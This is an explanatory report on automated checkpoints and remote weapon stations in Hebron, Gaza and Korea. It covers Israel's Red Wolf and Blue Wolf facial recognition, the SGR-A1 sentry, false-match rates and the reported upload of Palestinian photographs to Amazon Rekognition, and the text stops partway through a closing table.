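# Automated checkpoints and remote weapon stations: what the systems in Hebron, Gaza and Korea do, and what soldiers still do

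## The work of guarding a checkpoint or a border, and the systems that took over part of it

An automated checkpoint is a controlled crossing where cameras and software have taken over part of the soldiers' work, mainly identifying people. A remote weapon station is a gun or launcher on a motorised mount with cameras, which a person at a screen aims and fires. Israel uses facial recognition at checkpoints in the West Bank city of Hebron, has tested remotely operated turrets in the West Bank, and has mounted remotely operated machine guns on the Gaza fence. South Korea developed an armed sentry, the SGR-A1, for its border with North Korea, and lined that border with sensors and cameras.

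A guard does several different tasks in a shift, and a machine that does one of them well may be no help with another.

### The seven tasks

Take two people. One is a resident walking home through a turnstile. The other is a figure approaching a border fence at night.

| Task | The resident at the turnstile | The figure at the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A soldier sees a man step up to the gate. | A guard or a heat camera picks out a warm shape in the dark. |
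| Identify | The soldier reads his identity card, or software matches his face to a record. | The guard works out whether the shape is a person or a deer. |
| Decide on passage | The soldier checks whether this man may enter today. | A standing rule has settled it: nobody may cross. |
| Hold or release | The soldier unlocks the turnstile or leaves it locked. | The fence holds everyone. |
| Warn | The soldier shouts at him to stop and step back. | A voice from a loudspeaker orders the figure to halt. |
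| Use force | The soldier grabs him, fires tear gas or shoots. | A soldier fires, on the spot or from a distant screen. |
| Follow up | A patrol comes to arrest him, or a soldier searches his bag. | A patrol goes out to capture, search or rescue whoever is there. |

A problem with one task affects the others. A lieutenant who served in 2021 in the Civil Administration, the Israeli body that handles permits for West Bank Palestinians, gave an example to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli army veterans that collects soldiers' testimonies. Before soldiers had a phone app for looking people up, a patrol that wanted to know whether a Palestinian could walk through Gush Etzion Junction called its company's operations room. The company asked the brigade, and the brigade asked the District Coordination and Liaison office (DCL), the regional military office with access to the records.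 The answer took twenty minutes to half an hour. The lieutenant also recalled a platoon commander who did not have the app and so could not check whether a man walking from the supermarket was allowed to pass. While he waited for approval, the commander pointed a weapon at the man and shouted at him not to move.

The app shortened the wait but didn't change the rule that kept Palestinians from walking freely through the junction. Officials elsewhere make much of the decision about who can pass a checkpoint in advance, when they grant a permit or enter a restriction, and the soldier sees the result on a screen. The lieutenant said the app gave the soldier only very basic information, namely whether the person had permits or restrictions.

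### Hebron, where the hard part is knowing who someone is

A 1997 agreement split Hebron into H1, which the Palestinian Authority administers, and H2, which the Israeli army controls. H2 includes the Old City and, according to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), is home to about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers. Checkpoint 56 stands where Shuhada Street in H2 meets the Bab al-Zawiyeh area of H1. Palestinians who live in Tel Rumeida, the neighbourhood behind it, go through the checkpoint to reach work, school, shops and doctors. Settlers use other roads and do not have to cross it. Amnesty International's researchers counted two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras on the outside of the checkpoint.

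Access has tightened since that fieldwork. According to OCHA's *Movement and Access in the West Bank* (2026), a fact sheet from the United Nations humanitarian office, H2 had 34 of the West Bank's 89 permanently staffed checkpoints in December 2025. About 7,000 Palestinians live in the part of H2 with the strictest rules. Since October 2023 Israel has let only registered residents into that part, through three main checkpoints that generally open from 07:00 to 20:00. If one resident in ten went out and came back on a given day, that would make 1,400 crossings, or an average of about 36 an hour at each of the three.

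Detecting people takes almost no effort here, because they walk up to a locked turnstile and wait. The harder task is telling a registered resident from a cousin who lives just outside the line, or from someone the army wants to arrest. A mistake can keep a woman out of her own home or let through someone the soldiers are there to stop. Face matching addresses this task, which largely explains why the army put it at the turnstiles.

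Soldiers remained on the streets of Hebron. When Israeli forces installed a new iron gate at the entrance to the Old City in May 2026, more than 1,000 soldiers were protecting the 800 settlers, according to Arab News' *Israel further restricts Palestinian movement in Hebron with iron gate* (2026).

### The Demilitarized Zone, where the hard part is noticing anyone at all

The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea is a strip about 250 km long and 4 km wide. Ordinary travellers do not cross it, so a South Korean guard has no list of permitted people to check against. The guard only has to tell a person from an animal and a friend from an intruder. The harder task is watching so much ground in the dark with soldiers who get tired and bored.

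Velez-Green (2015) wrote in *The South Korean Sentry* that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to identify any human in the DMZ as an enemy. He thought this reasonable because fortifications keep civilians out and most North Korean refugees escape through China. He would not have accepted the same rule on the US-Mexico border, where the great majority of people who cross illegally are no military threat.

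His premise is not quite right even for Korea, since one South Korean farming village stands inside the zone. Knowing that someone is an intruder also doesn't settle what to do with him, because he may be a defector or a soldier giving himself up. The machines are of limited help in deciding. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute, found that armed sentries of this type recognise people mainly by heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender, a function that would be pointless if every intruder were a target.

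Lawyers disagree about whether a gun could lawfully fire on its own. According to SIPRI's summary of the dispute, some hold that a gun could never do so if it cannot tell civilians from soldiers or judge whether force is proportionate. Others think such a gun could, in a place where one may reasonably assume there are no civilians and where the circumstances make force proportionate, and they give the DMZ as their example. The Gaza fence fits that description far less well, because more than two million people live behind it and a person near the wire at night could be almost anyone.

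### Remote weapon stations, and the person in or on the loop

A remote weapon station lets a soldier operate a gun from a distance, using a screen and controls. The West Bank models are usually called "turrets". In the simplest stations, the soldier searches for the target, aims and fires, and motors move the gun to follow the controls. Some stations add a fire-control system, with sensors and software that track a chosen target and compute where and when to fire to hit it.

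SIPRI used a separate term, robotic sentry weapon, for a gun turret that can automatically detect and track people, and potentially fire at them. It found only three models in the world: the SGR-A1, Israel's Sentry Tech, and the Super aEgis II from the South Korean firm DODAAM. The two types look much alike, with a gun and cameras on a motorised mount, and a photograph doesn't show how much the software does.

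A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person acts, while one with a human on the loop can fire by itself unless a person stops it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) added a third category, a human out of the loop, for weapons that select targets and fire with no human input. It also counted on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous if the human supervision was too limited to make a difference. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supports autonomous weapons but warned that an operator who rubber-stamps each engagement is not an effective check.

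DODAAM first designed the Super aEgis II to carry out every step alone, including questioning and warning people through a speaker. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company reworked it to offer all three modes. In the in-the-loop mode, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives a manual command to shoot. DODAAM told reporters that every customer had chosen this mode. The same turret could therefore fire with or without an operator's command, depending on how its owner sets it up, and outsiders have little evidence of which mode is in use beyond what the maker or the army tells them.

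Both phrases come from the debate about weapons and concern only the sixth task, the use of force. They do not specify who watched, who identified the target or who gave the warning. They also do not fit a turnstile very well, because a soldier may have to press a button to let someone out but have had no part in drawing up the list of who may pass.

### The systems and their dates

- Red Wolf, the Israeli army's facial recognition system at Hebron checkpoints, was in use by 2020. A first sergeant who served in the city that year mentioned it in Breaking the Silence's *The military wants to enter the people into its system for control*.
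- Blue Wolf, the army's phone app for photographing and looking up Palestinians, appears in the same testimony.
- The West Bank turrets date from 2022. The newspaper Haaretz reported that September that the army had installed a remote-control crowd-dispersal system in Hebron. The other site is al-Aroub, a refugee camp north of the city.
- Sentry Tech, the remotely operated machine gun on the Gaza fence, completed development in 2007.
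- The SGR-A1 completed development in 2006. In July 2010, according to Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), the South Korean army had it on trial at a guard post on the southern side of the DMZ. SIPRI listed it as already retired in 2017.
- The sensors and cameras along South Korea's border fence are a separate system from the gun.

### Who saw what

The closest view of Red Wolf comes from a soldier who operated it at the turnstile. In an interview with Breaking the Silence, he described the colours on his screen, the number he was supposed to call when the system did not recognise someone, and the button that opened the gate. He is a good witness to those details, but he was in no position to know how often the software mistakes one face for another, or how alike two faces must look before it reports a match. His interview is also public only in edited form. The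 New Israel Fund, which gives grants to Breaking the Silence, published another translation and noted that it had cut the interview for length and clarity.

Amnesty International described the checkpoints from the residents' side. Its researchers visited Hebron and East Jerusalem in May and June 2022 and interviewed 21 people, seven of them in Hebron. Residents said they had passed through without showing a card, which is strong evidence that something recognised their faces. But the researchers had no access to the software, and they surveyed Hebron's cameras less thoroughly than Jerusalem's because they feared for their safety. They chose not to approach Israeli officials during the research, and the state had not replied by publication to a letter sent on 19 April 2023. Their account of what soldiers do at the checkpoints relied largely on testimonies from Breaking the Silence, so the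 two organisations' reports are not independent confirmations, although Amnesty International did report that two other soldiers, unconnected with the main witness, backed up his account. Amnesty International also campaigns for a ban on this use of facial recognition, which readers should bear in mind when weighing its conclusions but which gives little reason to doubt its researchers' count of 24 cameras.

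The Israeli army has published some material about these systems, most of it favourable. In a 2020 article on its website, it presented the Hebron operations room as a system that detects unusual movement and noise and alerts soldiers. The army acknowledged Blue Wolf in an instructional video, but when Amnesty International published its findings, the army had not officially confirmed that the app recognises faces.

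Evidence on the Korean gun is weaker. Officials refused to say how many guns they had installed in 2010, or where. Samsung Techwin, the maker, denied that the SGR-A1 could fire by itself, but Velez-Green pointed out that neither the company nor the government could easily have admitted such a capability. The gun's location is also in dispute. Velez-Green cited reports of a test in the DMZ, while SIPRI concluded that South Korea never fielded the gun there, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone. Many published accounts rely on one article in the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes, so they don't independently confirm one another. SIPRI also cited that article for the number of people needed to run each gun.

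News reports then blur the little information there is. Despite its headline, Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* explained that people control the weapons from a remote command centre. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* said the gun's heat and motion detectors could "identify and shoot" a target. Engadget reported that the sensors watched and raised the alarm while humans controlled the guns. All three described the same trial, but a reader who saw only one of them could conclude that the machine took over detection, or that it took over killing.

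The terms used for checkpoints are no more precise. According to Amnesty International UK's press release *Israel using previously unreported facial recognition system to automate apartheid*, Red Wolf uses its data to determine whether a person can pass. But the soldier in the Breaking the Silence interview pressed the button himself. Both descriptions can be true, because "determine" there doesn't distinguish between identifying someone, deciding whether they can pass and opening the gate. The army calls one Tel Rumeida checkpoint a terminal with a "smart screening position". *Permanently staffed*, a register of checkpoints by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, lists equipment there including an electronic screening room, a fence and a turnstile.

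Specialists try to distinguish "automated" from "autonomous". *Where to Draw the Line* (2021), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reserves "automated" for weapons over which a person keeps meaningful control and "autonomous" for those that select and attack targets without it. Reporters seldom make this distinction, and "AI-powered" can describe anything from face-matching to aiming software. "Remote-controlled" means that a person operates the system, but not necessarily that the person also has to spot the target. None of these labels is very informative unless it is tied to a specific task, such as automated detection with a soldier still giving the warning and pulling the trigger.

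## How the Hebron checkpoints recognise a face

Red Wolf automates identification by photographing a person at the checkpoint and searching for the face among stored photographs of Palestinians. Nobody who built the software has described it in public. Soldiers have described what they saw and typed, but the steps in between can only be inferred from how face-matching software generally works.

### From the camera to the soldier's screen

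A resident coming home to Tel Rumeida walks into an enclosed passage and stops at a turnstile with cameras facing him. A soldier who operated the system told Breaking the Silence there were about ten cameras, and Amnesty International says a Hebron checkpoint typically has 10 to 15. Because the resident is close to the cameras and has to stand still, the software gets a better picture than it would from a street camera.

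The software first finds the face in the image. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a long list of numbers. Its designers trained the network so that two pictures of one person give nearly the same numbers and pictures of different people give different ones. The software compares the new template with the templates in the gallery, the set of enrolled faces, and gives each pair a similarity score. If the best score is above the match threshold, the software reports that the two faces belong to the same person. It can then use the identity number tied to the enrolled face to fetch that person's record.

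The soldier saw only the result. He said the system captured a person's face before they came in and displayed it on his computer. For someone who came through often, the screen had already turned green before they took out a card, which made the crossing shorter "in theory". When the computer didn't recognise the face, the soldier took the person's identity card and typed in the number to bring up their record.

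A similarity score can drop even when both images show the same person. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, which describes the face-comparison software sold by Amazon's cloud division, lists the direction and strength of the light, the angle of the head, poor focus, low resolution and facial expression as possible causes. Scarves, glasses, hats and hands can cover part of the face, and sunburn or make-up can change skin tone. If Red Wolf's software has similar weaknesses, a resident coming home on a winter evening with a scarf over his chin is more likely to have to get his card out.

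Some of these checkpoints had facial recognition before the soldier's service in 2020. Amnesty International cites a 2019 United Nations count of six checkpoints in H2 with turnstiles, metal detectors and facial recognition. Amnesty could not establish which companies supply the software.

### Searching for a face and checking a card

Israel also uses face matching at large crossings where Palestinians with permits enter Israel for work. The traveller puts a card on a reader and looks into a camera. The software then confirms that he is the cardholder by comparing his face with the one photograph tied to that card, a process called one-to-one verification.

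Red Wolf can identify a person without the card by comparing their face with every photograph in the gallery, a method called one-to-many identification. A card gate makes one comparison per traveller, while searching a gallery of 33,000 faces takes 33,000 comparisons, any of which can be wrong.

The usual mistakes also differ. A card gate can wrongly accept someone only if he is carrying another person's card, so most of its errors are failures to recognise honest travellers. A one-to-many search can identify a man as someone else even though he has made no claim about who he is.

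A traveller at a card gate has to present a card, and so knows that a check is taking place, but a one-to-many search needs only a usable picture, and the person in it may not know that his face is in the database. Amnesty International regards one-to-many searches as mass surveillance, and its research in Hebron and East Jerusalem covered only these.

### How soldiers build the gallery

A search can only find people who are in the gallery, and at the checkpoint soldiers add them by hand. The cameras photograph everyone who passes. A soldier can open one of these photographs, at the time or afterwards, and type in the identity number of the person it shows. Soldiers call the result a "match". The soldier who spoke to Breaking the Silence said they keep matching a person's face to his number until the system "learns" the face and can recognise him without help.

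"Learns" could mean two things. Amnesty International writes that soldiers train and optimise the facial recognition algorithm, which would mean that their work changes how the software compares faces in general. But the soldier described typing numbers against pictures, which is enrolment. In most modern systems, enrolment stores another labelled template without changing the neural network. Having several templates of one man, made from photographs in different light and from different angles, makes it more likely that one will resemble him at a later scan. This would look like learning to a soldier at the screen. The testimony fits enrolment better, although it doesn't rule out that the army or a supplier also used the photographs to retrain the software.

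The soldier's battalion held a competition over who could enter the most new names. Such a contest rewards quantity, which can lead to errors in the gallery. If a soldier types a wrong digit, or links a number to the photograph of the next man in the queue, the software may later recognise the face correctly but bring up someone else's record. Nobody has published how often this happens, whether anyone checks the entries, or how long the army keeps photographs that no soldier has linked to a number.

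Amnesty International found that when residents have no entry in the database, the army enrols them without their knowledge or consent. Many residents depend on the checkpoint every day, so they can't easily avoid the cameras.

### Collecting faces with Blue Wolf

The checkpoint cameras miss anyone who doesn't use the checkpoints. Patrols record some of these people with Blue Wolf, the army's phone app. A first sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 told Breaking the Silence that his patrols had orders to collect ten faces.

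He said a soldier stops a man in the street, says good morning and asks for his identity card. The soldier types the number into the app and photographs the card and then the man's face. No one ever refused him, and he had not heard of anyone refusing another soldier. He said this was because the people being stopped can't say no.

The patrol commander chose whom to stop. The first sergeant photographed young men and left alone the man working in a shop and the old woman sitting outside her house. He said soldiers photographed women's identity cards but not their faces. If other patrols did the same, Blue Wolf's own street photographs are mostly of young men, and any search that uses them will find young men more easily than anyone else. The checkpoint cameras would not have this bias because they photograph everyone.

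Two soldiers who served in Hebron in 2020 said that the app ranked units by the number of faces they captured, and that commanders gave prizes to the top battalion. Based on their testimonies, Amnesty International put the highest score at more than 1,000 a week. At ten faces per patrol, 1,000 a week takes 100 patrols, or about 14 a day. A unit that kept up this rate and never photographed anyone twice would photograph as many people as H2's whole Palestinian population in 33 weeks. In practice, it must have photographed many people more than once, so the score is a poor guide to how many people the army enrolled.

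Soldiers also took photographs in people's homes. In what the army calls intelligence mapping, they enter a house, often at night, and record who lives there and how the building is laid out, without suspecting anyone there of an offence. Major General Tamir Yadai, the head of the army's Central Command, ordered an end to these raids. Amnesty International says they continued, and cites a video from September 2021 in which soldiers line up a family, including children, outside their home and photograph them.

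The first sergeant passed on to his soldiers the explanation that enrolment would make it easier for Palestinians to get through the checkpoint, but he did not believe it. He thought the army wanted the photographs for control. Before an arrest, he said, his unit typed the wanted man's name and number into Blue Wolf to see his face. If the man had never passed a checkpoint camera, there might be no picture, and the soldiers would not know whom they were looking for. The two explanations are compatible, because the same photograph can shorten a resident's wait at the checkpoint and help soldiers identify him when they come to arrest him.

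### What Wolf Pack holds

Blue Wolf reads from Wolf Pack, the army's database of West Bank Palestinians, which patrols could previously consult only by calling an operations room. Amnesty International, drawing on The Washington Post and a former soldier who works for Breaking the Silence, reports that Wolf Pack's records include a person's name, photographs, home, relatives, permits and car number plates, and whether Israel wants to arrest them. The aim is to profile every Palestinian in the West Bank. The Civil Administration collects some of this information. The Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, also shares and controls the data and decides, among other things, whom the army should arrest.

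The claim that Red Wolf uses the same database is an inference. Amnesty International sees a "high likelihood" of a connection because Wolf Pack and the Blue Wolf photographs appear to be the army's main up-to-date sources on Palestinians, and Red Wolf brings up similar information. Elsewhere in its report, Amnesty says outright that Red wolf is connected to larger databases. The more cautious wording is better supported, because no soldier or document has publicly described the link. Still, Red Wolf must get a person's status from somewhere, and it would be odd for the army to keep a second set of permits and arrest orders just for Hebron.

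Even a proven link to Wolf Pack would not show which photographs Red Wolf searches. Red Wolf could fetch records from Wolf Pack by identity number but search faces only against a small local gallery of people soldiers had enrolled in Hebron. Or it could search each face against every photograph in Wolf Pack. The soldier's account favours a local gallery, since the system recognised people who came through often and had to learn the others. If it had been searching good photographs of everyone in the West Bank, it should have recognised many people on their first visit.

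A soldier at a turnstile could not tell from the speed of a search whether the system was checking 33,000 faces or 3 million. ROC, an American face recognition company, advertises a search of 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. At that rate, searching 33,000 faces takes about four thousandths of a second and searching 3 million takes about a third of a second, both too short to notice.

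### How often a search picks out the wrong person

The size of the gallery matters a great deal for errors. Let f be the false match rate, the chance that the software wrongly reports two different people as the same person in a single comparison. The chance that it gets one comparison right is then 1 − f. If a man who is not in the gallery steps up to the camera, the software compares him with all N faces in it, and the chance that it gets every comparison right is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times. So the chance of at least one false match is

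1 − (1 − f)^N

The table applies this to galleries of three sizes. The first is about the number of Palestinians in the most restricted part of H2, the second is the Palestinian population of all of H2, and the third is roughly that of the West Bank.

| Faces in the gallery (N) | Chance of a false match if f is one in a million | Chance of a false match if f is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.7% | 0.007% |
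| 33,000 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 3% |

If f, the false match rate per comparison, is one in a million, the software would match a stranger to somebody in H2 about once in every 30 searches. In a search of the whole West Bank, it would nearly always return a false match, and it would return three on average. The rate would have to be about 90 times lower for a search of the larger gallery to produce as few false matches as a search of the smaller one.

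These figures are for people who are not enrolled. When a man is in the gallery, his own photograph will usually get the highest score, so software that reports only the best match will identify him correctly even if a few strangers also score above the threshold. The people most at risk of a false match are therefore first-time visitors and people whose own stored picture is poor. For example, an unenrolled cousin from H1 who looks like a registered resident could be let in on the resident's record, or he could be matched to the record of a man the army wants to arrest.

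The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. In practice they aren't independent, because brothers look alike, extended families in Hebron often live close together, and a dark or blurred photograph may resemble many others. Some people would never set off a false match, while a man with three similar-looking brothers might do so repeatedly. The formula therefore overestimates the risk of a false match for most people and greatly underestimates it for someone like him.

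A 2018 test gives a sense of what f can be in practice. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used Amazon's Rekognition to search for the 535 members of the US Congress in a gallery of 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, according to Amazon's response as reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. Putting that rate, about 5% of searches, and the gallery size into the formula gives an f of roughly one false match in every 465,000 comparisons. Even this low rate per comparison produced false matches for 28 politicians, in a gallery somewhat smaller than the population of H2. Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the match threshold at its default of 80%, which the company considers wrong for police work.

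### Where to set the threshold

The 80% in that dispute is a similarity score, not the probability that a match is correct. The operator sets the minimum score at which the software reports a match, and AWS tells customers that this setting directly affects the number of misidentifications. A higher minimum produces fewer false matches, but the software also fails to recognise more of the people who are in the gallery.

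The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of this software, measures two kinds of error separately. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) defines the false positive identification rate as the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return a match, and the false negative identification rate as the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return them. Both rates depend on the threshold and the size of the gallery, so a single "accuracy" figure is of little use to a buyer without the threshold and gallery size.

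NIST also distinguishes two ways of using a search. In an investigation, the software applies no threshold and returns a list of the closest faces for a person to review. In identification, it returns only faces that score above the threshold. Live systems often show just one. *About-Face*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group, describes police systems that scan the faces in a video feed, find the closest face on a watchlist and present it as the match if it scores above the threshold. The Hebron soldier's description of his screen, with a face and a colour, sounds like this type. A soldier who sees one answer has less reason to doubt it than one who has to choose among ten similar faces.

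When the software misses a match at a Hebron turnstile, the army loses little, because the soldier can ask for the person's card. If there were 1,400 crossings a day at the three main checkpoints and the software failed to recognise 1% of the people it should, 14 of them would have to show a card. At 5%, it would be 70. A false match can do more harm, since the soldier may act on the wrong person's record. A high threshold for declaring a match reduces that risk, but it also means more waiting for residents and more typing for soldiers, so someone who wanted the queue to move might set it lower. The army has not published Red Wolf's threshold or any figure for its accuracy.

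### What laboratory tests show

The best software has kept improving. In NIST's latest one-to-many results, from August 2026, the French company IDEMIA came first in every scenario using police mugshots, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026). It also came first in a scenario based on visa and border photographs. According to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the company reported over 40% fewer errors in visa identification than with the version it submitted in 2025.

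A gallery of 12 million is four times the Palestinian population of the West Bank, so the size of the population alone would not stop good modern software from searching everyone there. The 95% in the table assumes one particular error rate. A supplier can lower it a lot with a better algorithm, as can an operator by setting a higher threshold.

The tests are a much weaker guide to how well a particular checkpoint works. Companies send NIST prototypes, which may differ from what they sell. In an earlier round, NIST ran most of its searches on 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, taken live under reasonably controlled conditions, and used smaller sets for webcam pictures, profile views and photographs from uncontrolled settings. A turnstile camera probably falls somewhere between a mugshot and a webcam. Soldiers with phones, competing for prizes, also built part of the Hebron gallery,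 and a laboratory test of an algorithm does not cover wrongly typed identity numbers. Because the supplier of Red Wolf is unknown, outsiders cannot look up its algorithm in the NIST rankings.

### The photographs uploaded to Amazon

On 16 November 2026, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in The Guardian, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation, *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, an army department called Rolling Stone moved the photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv during the first months of the Gaza war. In early 2024 the department told Amazon that it wanted to use Rekognition, the software in the ACLU's test, on the photographs for a facial recognition project.

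The department shares its name with the Rolling Stone database. Soldiers across the army use the database as a central store of information on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026), a report on the Israeli news site ynet. The department's records include millions of photographs from identity cards, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an entry, based on a single news story, in a register of AI incidents.

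The origin of the uploaded pictures is less clear. The Guardian reported that soldiers routinely photographed displaced people at checkpoints inside Gaza after the ground invasion of October 2023, but ynet notes that it is not known whether the 3.5 million pictures came from there. Their source affects what the project could have been for. Identity-card photographs already have names attached and would make a ready gallery of known faces, while checkpoint photographs of unknown people would more likely be the faces someone wanted to identify.

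Accounts also differ on what the army did with Rekognition. The Jerusalem Post writes that the army reportedly used it early in the war to identify hostages and people suspected of terrorism. *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool* (Truzman, 2026) found that The Guardian had named Rekognition only when discussing the hostages, and had written of "facial recognition technology" when discussing the suspects. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* says that the technology compared checkpoint photographs with military databases to flag suspected militants. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short summary of coverage in Haaretz, says it remains unclear whether the system ever became operational. The upload and the stated plan to use Rekognition are the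 best-supported parts of the story, though ynet points out that The Guardian did not show the documents.

Truzman, who writes for HonestReporting, a pro-Israel group that criticises media coverage, complains that the investigation did not say how the army treated a match. Soldiers might have had to confirm it, or they might have taken it as enough to detain someone. His point is fair, and Bureau of AI likewise notes that the threshold and any human review remain unreported and that nothing ties Rekognition to a particular arrest. The threshold matters a good deal at this scale. If the 3.5 million photographs served as the gallery and the software made false matches as often as it did in the ACLU's test at the default setting, each search would return seven or eight wrong faces. A newer version of the software at a 99% threshold might return none.

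For public safety uses, Amazon recommends a threshold of at least 99%, which is higher than its default, and a human check of every result. It warns that even a score of 99% doesn't guarantee a match. AWS's *The facts on facial recognition with artificial intelligence* says that police and other public safety agencies should use the software only to narrow down the possible matches. This is advice to customers, and the published accounts don't show whether the army followed it.

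The best-known reports of misidentification in Gaza concern other software. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that facial recognition there had wrongly flagged civilians as militants, and The Intercept (2024) described the programme as combining a tool from the Israeli company Corsight with the face search built into Google Photos. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, cites whistleblowers who said that false matches at Gaza checkpoints led to wrongful arrests and interrogations. These cases show what can happen when soldiers act on a false match, but they are not evidence about the error rates of Rekognition or Red Wolf.

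The army declined to discuss the investigation with The Jerusalem Post, saying it does not talk about the contracts and services behind its operations. An AWS spokesperson told The Guardian that the company had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud and does not discuss customers without their consent. The spokesperson also denied that soldiers had worked from Amazon's offices in Tel Aviv, and described their visits as routine customer meetings. Even if AWS knew of the army's plan, as The Guardian reported, it may have been unable to see what the army did afterwards, in which case it could not have checked which threshold the army used.

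Amazon Worker Intifada, a group of Amazon employees, started one petition inside the company and another for the public, whose demands include ending sales of facial recognition technology to Israel, according to Saunders (2026), in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*. Her article says that the army had run 3.5 million photographs through Rekognition, which goes further than the upload and the plan.

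None of these accounts says that Rekognition runs the Hebron checkpoints. Red Wolf was recognising faces there in 2020, before Israel signed the cloud contract with Amazon and Google in 2021 and AWS opened its data centres in the country in 2023. But the database Rolling Stone reported on covers the West Bank, so the uploaded photographs may include Hebron residents.

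## What the soldier does after the screen turns green, yellow or red

Before the army put face-matching cameras at Hebron's turnstiles, soldiers identified people with a card, a photograph and a list. A first sergeant who served in the city in 2014 told Breaking the Silence that his unit checked everyone who entered H2 from H1 at the Shoter checkpoint. The soldiers had photographs of wanted people and a list of those to arrest on entry. They read each person's identity card first, then checked the name and photograph, and reported any match over the two-way radio. The sergeant remembered one arrest.

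Most of his account is about the body search. It was a tense period, and the soldiers singled out men between 20 and 30, kicked their legs apart and searched them hard. If a man resisted even slightly, they pinned him to the wall. The sergeant said the soldiers could not hit people, so they used the search as revenge. They kicked the wanted man more than the others.

Elsewhere in the West Bank, soldiers checked people using computers that did not match faces. They typed the last four digits of an identity number into a program, which one soldier, in testimony to Breaking the Silence, compared to playing bingo. The same soldier said that Palestinians could not cross the Reihan checkpoint at two in the morning, even if they were permanent residents, while a Jewish traveller could, so the unequal rules did not depend on face recognition.

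Soldiers at the Shoter checkpoint had a list of people to stop, and a stranger who wasn't on it was searched and let in. In 2015, after a wave of actual and alleged stabbing attacks, Israel declared most of H2 a closed military zone and admitted only Palestinians registered as permanent residents there, according to Amnesty International. Soldiers then needed a list of people to let in. Under that kind of rule, a man who is missing from the records can be kept out because the screen shows "unknown", even if nobody suspects him of anything.

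### Three people at the turnstile

The soldier who operated Red Wolf in 2020 told Breaking the Silence what he was supposed to do for each colour.

When the computer recognizes a resident's face, the screen turns green before he has taken out his card, but the turnstile stays locked. If he ignores the soldier and walks on, he gets stuck in it and has to come back. The soldier does whatever security check he chooses, tells the resident to go ahead, and presses a button to release the turnstile.

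The search therefore remains at the soldier's discretion, much as it was in 2014. Face matching saves only the time it takes to hand over a card and type in the number. If that takes 20 seconds and a body search takes two minutes, removing the card check shortens the crossing by a seventh. This may be why the soldier said the system made things quicker for residents only "in theory".

The soldier enters the number on the next man's card and the screen turns yellow, which the soldier said means unidentified or unknown. He then has to phone the DCL, which tells him what to do. (The New Israel Fund's edited translation has him calling divisional headquarters, but in the original he mentions the division but names the DCL.) If the cameras fail to recognise a face, he may not have to call, because he can type in the card number and may still get a green. By his description, he makes the call when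 the computer can't find a person's record.

He did not say how long the call takes. Patrols that had to reach the DCL through their company and brigade waited 20 to 30 minutes for an answer, and a direct call should be faster. But if the soldier kept the turnstile shut for even 20 minutes, about a dozen more people would arrive, at the average of 36 crossings an hour estimated earlier for H2's main checkpoints. That would give the soldier good reason to avoid calling.

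In practice he seems never to have made it. He called yellow a computer bug and said he had "never really" had one. That could mean he never saw a yellow, or that he saw a few and didn't take them seriously. In the New Israel Fund's version he says that it never happened, which loses this ambiguity and is one reason to prefer the original.

The only people he described turning back himself were those without an identity card. This seems to conflict with the accounts of the residents who told Amnesty International that they had crossed without showing one. Perhaps soldiers let through people whose faces came up green and turned back those who had no card and whose faces the system did not recognize. Or different soldiers may have applied different rules.

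A red screen meant the army wanted the person arrested. The protocol was for the operator to lock down the whole turnstile and call other soldiers to make the arrest. The operator never saw this happen either. He said Palestinians "are not idiots" and that there were other ways through.

One soldier's memory of his own shifts isn't enough to explain the lack of reds. Wanted men may have stayed away because they knew about the cameras, in which case the system restricted their movements without catching anyone. But they would also have had reason to avoid a soldier with a list and a radio, as in 2014. Or there may have been few wanted men in that part of the city.

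The colours seem to mean something different on the army's phones than at the turnstile. Elizabeth Dwoskin, the Washington Post reporter who investigated Blue Wolf, said in WNYC Studios' *Israeli Military Surveillance Program Targets And Monitors Palestinians Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) that red meant a patrol should arrest a person, yellow that it should detain him, and green that it should let him pass. At the turnstile, yellow means that the computer can't identify the person, so a soldier who moved from patrols to the checkpoint could easily treat an unknown man as a suspect.

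### Who gave the status, who applies it and who can overrule it

Before the screen shows a colour, other people have made decisions about the person at the gate, often in offices away from the checkpoint. The soldier applies those decisions, and someone else may have the power to change them.

| Colour | Who settled the person's status beforehand | Who applies it at the turnstile | Who can overrule it |
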